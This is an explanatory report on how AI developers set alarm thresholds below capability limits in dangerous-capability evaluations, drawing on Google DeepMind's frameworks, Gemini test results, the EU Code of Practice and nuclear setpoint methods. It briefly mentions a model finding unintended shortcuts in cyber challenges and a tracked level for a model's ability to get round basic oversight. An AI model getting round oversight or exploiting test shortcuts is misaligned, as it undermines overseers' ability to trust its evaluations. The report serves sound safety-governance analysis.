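# Setting alarm thresholds for dangerous-capability evaluations below hard limits

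## What an alarm point is and why it sits below the limit

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform tasks that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone produce a pathogen. AI developers run these evaluations at intervals during a model's development and before its release, and use the results to decide how strongly to protect it. Twelve companies had published policies for these decisions by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR, which also tests models. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

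An alarm point is a test score somewhat lower than the one that corresponds to a hard limit. When a model reaches it, the developer starts to act. The gap exists because the tests are imprecise and because time passes between them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, focuses on the second reason, explaining that nobody can run evaluations constantly, so a model could cross a limit between tests, before anyone had prepared the safeguards. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they choose a trip setpoint, the instrument reading at which a plant's protection system acts.

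### What goes into an evaluation and what comes out

The first input is a specific version of the model. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses will score badly on a hacking test even if it can hack well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore recommends testing versions without safeguards that suppress their abilities.

The harness is the setup around the model, which includes the prompts, the tools the model may use, its memory, its limits on time and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the scoring. Two teams that test the same model with different harnesses can get different scores even if neither makes a mistake.

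The tasks are nearly always proxies, because the harmful act is off limits or too expensive to stage. No one can ethically check whether an amateur with an AI model could build a biological weapon, but a tester can check whether the model answers multiple-choice questions about synthesising a pathogen. Testers also use open-ended questions that a person marks, agent tasks in which the model takes real actions with software tools, and uplift trials, in which people attempt something difficult with the model's help. Cyber testers often borrow from capture-the-flag competitions, where a contestant breaks into a prepared system, finds a hidden piece of text (the flag) and submits it as proof.

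What a task measures depends a good deal on the test conditions. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe a task in which a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of code to reach hidden information. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may reproduce a known solution. If it did not, the model may still look the flaw up online, and the tester then learns only that it can use published discoveries, not that it can make new ones. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have the internet.

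Scoring turns the model's attempts into a number. The simplest rule is pass or fail. In its paper, Google DeepMind prefers rules that register gradual improvement, for example by giving credit for milestones within a task. This matters for alarms because if a test's score stays near zero until the model is dangerous and then jumps, no score below the limit is useful as an alarm point.

All this produces a score, such as "65% of tasks solved", and a judgement about how close the model is to the limit. People base that judgement on the score and whatever else they know. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, reflects how little the score shows on its own. A company that signs it must report the results together with the tasks, the scoring method, the efforts made to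 get the model's best performance and, where they exist, the scores of human participants. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

### The limit, the alarm point and the margin

The hard limit is the level of capability that a model must not reach unless stronger safeguards are in place. People usually write it in words. Gekker and colleagues' running example is the threat from a software developer who works at a power plant or a similar site and has no security training. One limit they propose is the ability to generate malicious code and move from machine to machine inside the site's network with a high probability that standard security products will miss it.

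The limit score is the evaluation score that the developer takes to correspond to the hard limit. Gekker and colleagues say that any capability threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond strongly to the threat, and that experts who look at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has passed it. They want people to argue about what a threshold means while the test is being designed, well before a release depends on the answer. A limit score is easy to measure and agree on, since anyone can see whether 71 is more than 70, but its link to the threat is weaker. The score doesn't guarantee that a model that reaches it has the ability described in the hard limit, or that a model just below it lacks that ability.

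The alarm point follows by subtraction:

**alarm point = limit score − margin**

All three quantities are in the units of the test, here percentage points. The margin, which some company policies call a safety buffer, has four parts. Random error is as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, such as luck in which tasks the suite contains. One-directional error, which engineers call bias, is known to push readings one way, as when testers give a model poor tools and so underrate it. Drift is a change in scores caused by the test or its surroundings, such as a revised harness, while the model's capability stays the same. The growth allowance covers the capability that later training and new tools will add before the developer runs the next test and responds to it.

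A perfect test would remove the need to allow for random error, one-directional error and drift, but not for growth. The developer would still need an alarm below the limit, because the model it tests in six months will probably be more capable. Adding tasks to a suite can therefore shrink the margin but not eliminate it. Because the margin has to allow for growth, developers have sometimes expressed all of it as a number of months or an amount of "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). To convert such a margin into points on a test, someone has to estimate how many points a model gains per month or per unit of compute.

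Measure 4.1 of the Code requires something close to this margin. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must apply a "safety margin" that takes into account improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and the chance that someone circumvents or disables the safeguards. The last item does not fit in the subtraction above, because a broken safeguard raises the danger without changing what the model would score. A company has to deal with it when it judges the safeguards. Measure 4.1 gives no figure or method of calculation, but the margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and the company has to justify its choice.

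A very large margin has drawbacks. Gekker and colleagues point out that an evaluation that is too strict restricts useful models for no reason and can lead people to distrust the test by the time a real danger appears.

### Thresholds on risk, on capability and on compute

The word "threshold" often causes confusion in this field because writers use it for limits on different quantities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds on risk, capability and training compute.

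A risk threshold states the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. Older industries have such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in ten thousand per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. An equivalent for AI, like the one Koessler and colleagues sketch, would cap the increase in the probability that cybercriminals use a given system to cause a given amount of damage. That probability is hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, observes that aviation regulators can draw on empirical data and well-understood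 failure modes, and that AI has no comparable record.

At the other extreme is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can count these operations and forecast the total before training begins. But it is a crude guide to danger, because better algorithms let a smaller model acquire harmful abilities, and a very large model may have none worth worrying about. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected its systemic-risk duties to fall on some 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that the compute threshold may soon stop singling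 out the most advanced models, since estimates suggest that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both want compute to serve only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

Capability thresholds lie between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, and an evaluation score bears directly only on them. A compute threshold is checked by counting computation, so the score is irrelevant to it. Relating a score to risk requires further assumptions about who will use the model, what those people could already do without it, and how well their targets defend themselves. Gekker and colleagues note that malicious code which basic security software would catch will probably do no damage in a well-monitored network. The same test result can therefore mean high risk in one place and low risk in another.

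Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They recommend this because risk estimates are poor, and they would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates became reliable. Another reason to base an alarm on capability is that a developer must be able to measure the quantity repeatedly in the same way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a sensible standard that evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold. That standard is currently very hard to meet when the quantity is expected harm.

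### Alarm points and lower hard limits

A company may set more than one hard limit for the same kind of harm, and the lower one is easy to mistake for an alarm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has both a lower limit and an alarm. Version 3.1, of April 2026, introduced "tracked capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. They sit below the "critical capability levels", which concern severe harm. The tracked levels are also hard limits, because once a model reaches one, Google will release it to outside users only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The framework's alarms are called alert thresholds. Reaching one triggers an assessment of how near the model is to the critical level, and the findings shape a response plan.

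Reaching an alarm point starts an inquiry, while reaching a hard limit requires safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same two consequences, "deeper inspection" and, in some cases, "heightened safeguards", but uses "threshold" for the point at which either begins.

Confusing alarm points with hard limits causes two problems. If a company treats its alarm point as a ban, widening the margin below the hard limit delays products, and whoever calculates the margin will come under pressure to keep it small. If it treats a lower hard limit as the alarm for a higher one, it has no warning before the lower limit, so each hard limit needs its own alarm point below it. Without one, a model could reach the limit before the required safeguards are built, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards against the gravest cyber and biological risks can take a long time to prepare.

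The Code's "trigger points" are the points at which a company runs a lighter test. The company may define them by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. They differ from alarm points, which are results that the test may return.

### A running example: 120 cyber tasks

Suppose a developer tests a model on 120 capture-the-flag cyber tasks, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. The hard limit is the ability to guide a programmer with no security training through a network intrusion that standard defences would miss. After consulting specialists, the developer sets the score for that limit at 70%, or 84 tasks.

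Each task is worth about 0.83 percentage points, so the alarm point can only be set in steps of that size. Setting it at 83 tasks, or 69.2%, would make sense only if the test were accurate to within a single task and the model did not improve before the next test. An alarm at 42 tasks, or 35%, would leave room for very large errors, but it would also go off for models with no prospect of reaching the limit soon.

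Suppose the developer's newest model solves 78 tasks, a score of 65%, which is six tasks short of the limit score. The developer does not know how many of those six could be due to chance, how many more tasks the model would have solved with better prompts and tools, whether a recent change to the harness moved the score, or how many tasks the next few months of training will add. Whether 65% should already have set off the alarm depends on these four unknowns and on how long the developer would need to put the safeguards in place.

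## How AI developers set and use alarm thresholds

Google DeepMind first published rules for an alarm below its hard limits in May 2024, and its reports on Gemini models show how it has responded when a model reached an alarm threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to decide how to handle models that might have crossed a limit. The European Union's Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to keep a safety margin. Neither Google's rules nor the Code gives the margin as a number, so neither would settle whether a score of 65% in the running example should have set off the alarm.

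### Google's alert threshold, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) used a "pass" on a set of tests called early warning evaluations as its alarm. A pass meant that the model might reach a critical capability level, Google's name for a hard limit on severe harm, before the company ran the tests again. Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and it promised an "adequate safety buffer" to cover the time between tests.

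The main text doesn't specify the size of the buffer, but the test intervals imply a minimum. If a developer may increase effective compute sixfold before it tests again, the alarm has to go off at least that much compute below the limit. It has to go off earlier still if the test tends to underrate models, or if the safeguards take longer to build than the next model takes to train. From the beginning, Google also said that if a model set off the alarm before the safeguards were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold, or add other measures, such as more precise early warning tests.

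Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) introduced the term "alert threshold" and replaced the fixed testing intervals with an intention to test the company's most powerful models "regularly". Without a fixed interval, readers can no longer work out a minimum buffer.

Version 2.0 also had two provisions for an alarm threshold set too high or too low. If models were improving so fast that the buffer was no longer adequate, Google could test more often or adjust the threshold, which in practice would mean lowering it to give an earlier warning. If a model reached the threshold while still "quite distant" from the limit, the second provision left the threshold in place but allowed the response plan to add further assessments to show when the model needed stronger safeguards.

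Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) kept both provisions. For the limits concerning models that speed up or automate AI research and development, it also allowed the alarm to rest on evidence other than test scores. Google reasoned that in other fields, outsiders might work much harder than its own testers to get dangerous help from a model, but that no outside group was likely to put significantly more effort than Google into using AI for AI research. Google's own experience of how much its models were accelerating that research was therefore useful evidence.

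Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) allows the same freedom for every critical level. Alert thresholds "may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments, and other sources of information", so an alarm can now be a judgement without a score. The glossary places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, to allow for a model reaching the critical level before the next full assessment. A marginal gap is large enough for this purpose only if models improve slowly between assessments.

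The other change lets Google DeepMind reset the alert threshold after an alarm, as part of its response plan, if it judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. The purpose is to keep a suitable buffer. This clause replaced the one about further assessments. When a model has reached the threshold but is still far from the limit, resetting the threshold will nearly always mean raising it. The text doesn't limit how far or how often Google DeepMind may do that.

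Google defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels. For the lower, tracked levels, it uses early warning evaluations to judge how close a model is to reaching them, but it does not state at what point preparations begin.

In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's website listed version 3.1 as the newest. The company's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model still uses the tracked levels that version 3.1 introduced.

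### The Gemini cases

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that neither had reached the limit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the next generation more fully.

The cyber test had 50 capture-the-flag challenges. Google rated 12 of them "hard", meaning they would suit an experienced professional. Each one covered a single bottleneck in an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The model could run commands and Python scripts and search the web. Google gave it between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This generous rule makes the test less likely to underrate the model. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the 2.5 models had solved 6.

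On two of the 11 challenges it solved, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Specialists read the records of those attempts and concluded that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved them in the intended way. Google counted both as successes. Without them the score would have been 9, still well above the earlier models' scores. Counting doubtful successes is cautious because it can only make the alarm go off sooner.

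This result put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold. The 2.5 models had also reached it, with about half as many challenges solved. The report's main text does not give the threshold as a score, so readers cannot tell how far above it Gemini 3 Pro was or whether the threshold had moved.

Only one hard challenge was left unsolved, so the set could barely measure any further improvement. Google had expected this and had commissioned a second set of 13 challenges. Each simulates a whole attack that the model must complete in stages, such as finding a way in, exploiting a flaw, mapping the network and then exploiting another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Based on these preliminary results, Google judged that the model was below the limit, but it kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

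Zero out of 13 is good evidence that the model could not yet carry out such attacks reliably by itself, but weaker evidence of how far it was from being able to. If the model could solve one in five challenges of this type, about 5% of random sets of 13 would still contain none that it could solve. A score of zero also doesn't show whether the model has made progress towards the limit. The limit concerns how much a model helps human attackers, and a model that gets stuck halfway through an attack may still save a skilled attacker a good deal of time and money.

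The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was stronger again at cyber tasks. It too reached the alert threshold but not the limit, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party copy of Google's document. By then at least four Gemini models had reached the cyber alert threshold. Once several models in a row have set off an alarm, the developer needs a harder test to tell whether the newest one is closer to the limit than the last.

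Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and at first the company could not rule out that the model had also reached the limit. Further analysis persuaded Google that the model had not. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did not reach even the alert threshold.

The multiple-choice scores in the report do not explain this. Google found statistically significant improvements on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, with a notable gain over Deep Think on cloning questions. It found no significant change on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories.

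The definition of the limit had changed. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the limit was a model that could significantly help someone with few resources use scientific protocols, making that person substantially more able to cause a mass-casualty event. By November 2025, it was a model whose help to people with low to medium resources would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. Google describes the revised framework as better calibrated to real-world harm.

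Google also considered new evidence, including preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. Novices in the trial attempted laboratory work with either language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. Google's specialists found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers to open-ended questions were mostly accurate but lacked the detail that an attacker with modest resources would need.

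The new definition and the new evidence may well both be improvements, but they appeared together. Google DeepMind's report does not show whether Deep Think would have set off the revised alarm, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the new definition from that of the new evidence.

The cyber limit changed in a similar way. To reach it in version 2.0, a model had to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more" compared with the AI tools of 2024. The definition in the Gemini 3 Pro report has no figure and refers to expected harm. This goes against the advice of Koessler and colleagues to rely mainly on capability thresholds while estimates of harm remain poor.

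Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger two other alarms. To test for harmful manipulation, Google recruited 610 people and compared how much talking with the model and reading flashcards changed their beliefs and behaviour. The model was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google reported that the results were not near the alert thresholds. To test AI research ability, Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that each take a human engineer several hours. The model's total score was "substantially below" the alert threshold. Google also concluded from this score that the model could not yet substantially accelerate AI progress, so it used one test as the alarm for two limits.

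### When a developer cannot rule out a limit

Google's Gemini 3 Pro report also describes a margin at the limit itself. When Google decides whether a model may have reached a critical capability level (CCL), it allows for several sources of uncertainty, including weaknesses in its tests and in its assumptions about attackers. If the evidence does not exclude this possibility, Google labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly.

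Under this approach, the developer can act when it cannot rule out that the model is dangerous, without first showing that it is. But the size of the margin depends on how uncertain the experts are after they see the results. An alarm point is easier to check because the developer sets it before anyone knows the score.

Anthropic made the same type of decision about Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its evidence included trials of how much the model could help people acquire biological weapons, probing by experts, and virology tasks. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model provided enough help to require AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards, and it released the model with those safeguards.

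On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical-level model in a post called *Path to Astra*.

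Both companies were unsure about a model that already existed and might already have been over the limit. Such a label can lead to the right safeguards, but only if the developer has them nearly ready. An alarm point is meant to start the preparation earlier, ideally with a previous model. If the safeguards for Critical cyber capability had taken six months to build, a warning on 7 August would have come five months too late for the designation on 1 September.

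The latest Gemini results are harder to place. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared in October 2026, and thezvi, the newsletter of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes its summary. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" three thresholds:

- the critical level for cyberattacks
- the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in respect of biological information
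- the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to notice how people are using and overseeing it, and to get round basic oversight

Harmful manipulation is not one of the three. According to its headings, the report found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, but did find that some parts of it are automated, with humans still involved.

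The word "approaching" matters here. The Gemini 3 Pro report concerns the case where Google might be unable to rule out that a model is at the limit, whereas a model approaching a limit has only done what an alert threshold exists to detect. Under Google's rules, the alert calls for an assessment and a response plan, while a model at the limit needs the full safeguards and a safety case, a structured argument that they are sufficient. Google put safeguards in place for Argon, but the summary's wording does not show whether Google treated the model as near the limits or as possibly at them.

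### Margins in words

The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin to cover uncertainties that include improvements in capability after the assessment and the failure of safeguards. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework lists both in almost the same words, but lets the company choose whether to consider them.

The Code also lists the past accuracy of similar assessments, which is the factor that comes closest to providing a way to calculate the margin. A company that keeps its old assessments can compare them with what it later learned about the same models. If its tests have repeatedly underestimated models' capabilities by a certain amount, the margin should be at least that large.

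| Rules | Is the margin a number? | Is there a calculation behind it? | Who may move the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 1.0 (2024) | No, it is "adequate" | None in the main text, though the test intervals imply a minimum | Not stated |
| Google, versions 2.0 and 3.0 (2025) | No | None given | Google, if progress makes the buffer inadequate |
| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | No, it is "marginally earlier" than the limit | None given | Google, including after a model has reached the alarm |
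| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No, it is "appropriate" | The company must justify its choice | The company chooses the margin |

"Google" in the last column could mean a number of people. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a critique by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds the section on governance thin. It points out that Google does not state who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but it does not commit to when it will do so or what they will see.

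In August 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT, citing Quartz, reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) that Google was moving 90 specialists who assess its models from DeepMind to the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Their work includes testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Some of them worried that the move would limit their independence and their access to the developers. Helen King, the vice-president in charge of the team, said that its work would not change and that it would keep its access to DeepMind and to computing resources. The move does not show that anyone's judgement will suffer, but it matters more than it would if the alarm were a fixed score, because such an alarm would go off whichever department the testers belonged to.

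### Fixed numbers and expert judgement

Developers have good reasons not to rely on a number alone. In cybersecurity, the same test score can indicate different levels of risk at different times. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk are "inherently difficult" to establish because new vulnerabilities keep appearing and defenders keep patching old ones. A model that solves 70% of a test suite built around last year's flaws may be less of a threat once organisations have fixed them.

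Reviewers can also notice things that a score doesn't show. A simple pass-or-fail rule would have counted Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcuts as passes, and a rule against shortcuts would have rejected them, in both cases without anyone examining them. Specialists saw that the model could probably have solved the challenges properly. In biology, Google DeepMind treats multiple-choice scores as only an indirect signal, since the knowledge they test is necessary for an attacker but not sufficient. A fixed alarm on such a score could go off for a model that knows the theory but is of no practical use in a laboratory.

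A developer that relies on judgement can explain away almost any test result. Mowshowitz sees all the leading companies moving towards "holistic" assessment, in which they run many tests and then judge the results as a whole. He thinks that this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear careful. He adds that the three major developers' practical decisions have seemed reasonable to him so far, but that none of them is willing to commit to anything. A good record offers some reassurance, but less about a future decision in which the commercial stakes are higher and the evidence is more ambiguous.

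Much of this conflict disappears if a fixed score determines when an inquiry starts and experts determine what it concludes. The experts can still find the model harmless, but nobody can avoid the inquiry by deciding in advance that it is unnecessary. Version 2.0 of Google's framework came close to this, with a specific alert threshold for the tests and an expert assessment afterwards. In version 3.1, expert assessment can also help determine whether a model has reached the threshold.

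### Raising an alarm after it has sounded

A developer sometimes has good reason to raise an alarm threshold, for example because it set the threshold cautiously before it knew how test results related to real attacks. One Gemini model after another set off the cyber alert, but as far as Google could tell, none reached the limit. Every needless response takes time from the few specialists who can assess these risks.

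The objection is that the developer decides whether to raise the threshold at a bad time, when it has a finished model, knows the score and wants to release the product. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind may raise the threshold if it finds that the risks are acceptable and the model is distant from the limit. It makes both findings itself and has published no definition of "distant".

The invented suite of 120 cyber tasks shows what can go wrong even if everyone is honest. The limit score is 70%, or 84 tasks. Suppose the developer set the alarm at 60%, or 72 tasks, and the newest model sets it off by solving 65%, or 78 tasks. Specialists study the results and decide that the model is still far from being able to guide an untrained programmer through a network intrusion, so the developer raises the alarm to 67.5%, or 81 tasks.

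The margin has fallen from 10 percentage points to 2.5, although the test is no more accurate than before and the next model will arrive no later. If that model solves six more tasks than the current one, scores will go from below the new alarm to the limit in a single step.

If the specialists are right, the developer has corrected the wrong number. If a model that scores 65% is far from the hard limit, then 70% on this suite does not correspond to that limit. The developer should raise the limit score or find a harder suite, and then subtract the full margin again. With a corrected limit score of 80%, a 10-point margin puts the alarm at 70%. This alarm is higher than the one set by the specialists' first decision, but it keeps the full protection against test errors and future growth.

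This gives outsiders a way to judge whether a developer is justified in raising an alarm threshold. The developer should be able to show that it misestimated either the limit score or one of the errors and allowances that make up the margin. If it can't, it has accepted a smaller margin. Outsiders can check this only if the developer publishes the old threshold, the new one and the results that led to the change, or shares them in confidence with outside reviewers. The GovAI critique notes that Anthropic has committed to seek external review of its Risk Reports, its published accounts of the risks from its models, under certain conditions, and that Google has made no comparably specific commitment.

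Google's handling of Gemini 3 Pro, under the earlier rules, suggests another option. The company left the cyber alert threshold in place, reported that the model had reached it, and used a harder set of challenges to judge how far the model was from the limit. Readers can see both results and disagree with the conclusion. To make the harder set the new alarm, Google would also have to choose the score that triggers an alert, preferably while models still solve none of the 13 challenges.

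## How nuclear plants calculate a trip setpoint

A nuclear reactor's protection system starts a shutdown or another protective action when an instrument reading reaches a trip setpoint. American plants once chose many of these setpoints without allowing enough for drift in instrument readings. The preface to *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000), a recommended practice from what is now the International Society of Automation, traces the industry's standard for calculating setpoints to the mid-1970s. By then, plants had reported many setpoints that had moved past their permitted values.

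The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates these plants, endorses the standard's 2018 edition in Revision 4 of its Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). A plant may use another method if it can show that the method satisfies the regulations. The nuclear method produces a number that another engineer can check, which Google's framework and the EU's Code of Practice do not.

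Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012), written for a planned reactor called mPower, includes a complete example for an instrument channel, the chain of equipment from a sensor to the device that triggers the protection. This channel measures pressure, which is dangerous if it rises too high.

### From the safety limit down to the setpoint

The highest value is the safety limit. US regulations define it as a limit on an important process variable, such as pressure or temperature, that protects the physical barriers that guard against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity.

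The analytical limit, which is below the safety limit, is the value at which the plant's safety analysis assumes that protection begins. Engineers model the worst accidents the plant must withstand and check that the variable will stay within the safety limit if protection begins by this point. The two limits differ because instruments take a moment to respond and control rods take time to enter the core, and the pressure may keep rising meanwhile.

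An analytical limit can also substitute for a safety limit on something that plants cannot measure directly. The NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*, which include unissued staff replies from about 2015 with no regulatory standing, give the example of fuel temperature in pressurised-water reactors. Plants keep it within its safety limit by setting analytical limits on variables that they can measure.

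Analytical limits normally leave out the inaccuracy of the instruments. Engineers allow for that by subtracting the channel uncertainty, an estimate of how far the whole chain of equipment could be wrong. The result is the limiting trip setpoint, the highest setting that still gives adequate assurance of a trip before the analytical limit:

**limiting trip setpoint = analytical limit − channel uncertainty**

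If the danger is that a variable falls too low, such as the water level in a vessel, they add the uncertainty instead.

Technicians aim for a lower value, the nominal trip setpoint, which leaves some extra room that the engineers choose by judgement. Babcock & Wilcox call only this extra room the "margin". For an AI alarm point, the margin is the whole distance to the limit score, so its nuclear equivalent is the channel uncertainty plus the extra room. The nominal setpoint can't be too low, because ordinary fluctuations in pressure would trip the reactor for no reason.

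The allowable value lies between the nominal and limiting setpoints. It is the highest setpoint that technicians can find during a periodic test of the channel and still regard the analytical limit as protected.

All these values are settings, and the channel may trip at a different pressure. An NRC draft guide also called *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), which the agency never issued in final form, explains the difference. The setpoint is a fixed number, but the actual trip point is the measured setpoint plus an unknown error, and it can vary from one occasion to the next. A calculation can make a trip beyond the analytical limit sufficiently unlikely, but it cannot guarantee where a particular trip will happen.

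### The errors in a channel

Babcock & Wilcox's list of possible errors runs to more than a dozen items, and not all of them apply to every channel. They fall into these groups:

- **Sensor accuracy:** the error that the manufacturer specifies for the sensor.
- **Calibration:** the error of the equipment that technicians use to check the sensor, and the small range within which they may leave the setting.
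- **Drift:** a change in the reading over time that has nothing to do with the pressure or the surroundings.
- **Surroundings:** the effects of temperature, humidity, vibration and variations in the power supply.
- **Accident conditions:** the effects of the heat, radiation or shaking that an accident or earthquake could cause.
- **Process effects:** errors that arise outside the instrument, for example when a change in the density of a fluid alters the reading.

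The channel has to work during an accident, when conditions around it may be harsh. Calibration under normal conditions does not show how a sensor behaves in a room full of steam. Engineers therefore check whether an accident could expose each piece of equipment to harsh conditions where it is located. If so, they use the errors expected in those conditions.

Digital equipment removes some of these errors. A setpoint stored in software doesn't drift, but the sensor that supplies the reading still can.

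### Combining the errors

Engineers combine random, independent errors by root-sum-square, which means squaring each error, adding the squares and taking the square root. Errors of 3 and 4 psi (pounds per square inch) combine to 5 psi, whereas adding them would give 7. Adding them would assume that all the errors reach their worst values together and push the reading the same way. That is very unlikely, since some will raise the reading while others lower it.

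Engineers can combine independent errors by adding their squares because the variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances, and variance is the square of the standard deviation. They must first state every error at the same number of standard deviations. If one error is stated at two standard deviations and another at three, the total is meaningless.

Squaring also gives large errors far more influence than small ones. An error of 10 psi and an error of 1 psi combine to 10.05 psi. Babcock & Wilcox therefore lets engineers ignore a random error smaller than a tenth of the others in the same device.

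Errors that share a cause tend to rise and fall together, so engineers cannot rely on them to cancel. They add these dependent errors first and treat the total as a single error in the root-sum-square. For example, if errors of 3, 4 and 12 psi are all independent, the result is 13 psi. If the two smaller ones share a cause, they count as a single error of 7 psi, and the result is 13.9 psi.

One-directional errors stay outside the square root, and engineers add them in full:

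**channel uncertainty = √(a² + b² + c² + …) + one-directional errors**

Here a, b and c are the independent random errors, including any combined groups. If engineers know the size and direction of a one-directional error, they can often correct the calibration for it and leave it out of the sum. If they know its size but not its direction, they assume it runs in the dangerous direction. Babcock & Wilcox treats random errors the same way when their distribution is too irregular for root-sum-square.

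Whether engineers add errors or combine them by root-sum-square makes a large difference to the result, so the NRC's 2014 draft asked them to justify their choice. To use root-sum-square, they would have had to show that the errors combined this way were statistically independent and either followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) or were bounded by one.

### The 95/95 criterion

Engineers estimate the range of each error from a limited number of measurements. Under the 95/95 criterion, they must be at least 95% confident that this range contains at least 95% of all errors of that kind. The criterion therefore allows a few errors to fall outside the range. Engineers need the confidence level because their sample may happen to contain unusually small errors, which would make the estimated range too narrow.

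Under this rule, a smaller sample requires a larger allowance for error, even if the calculated standard deviation is the same. For normally distributed errors with a known standard deviation, the range is 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the average. With a sample of 100 measurements, the multiplier rises to about 2.2, and with ten it rises to about 3.4.

Earlier editions of the industry standard did not specify how cautious the estimate of each random error had to be. The 2018 edition, which the NRC endorses in Revision 4, requires 95/95. If there are too few data for a statistical estimate, engineers must choose a value large enough to bound the error, document their reasons, and use that value in the calculation as if it met 95/95.

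Companies objected to the 95/95 criterion when the NRC consulted on its 2014 draft. Some could not get the necessary data from manufacturers. Others warned that strict compliance could make the uncertainties so large that setpoints would fall within the normal operating range. In their unissued replies, the NRC staff called 95/95 "a desirable goal rather than a necessary condition" and wanted engineers to use the best data available and explain why. But they disagreed with a suggestion to treat the largest error in a small sample as three standard deviations, which would have cut it by a third before it entered the calculation. They thought engineers should use the largest error unaltered, since chance affects how large it is.

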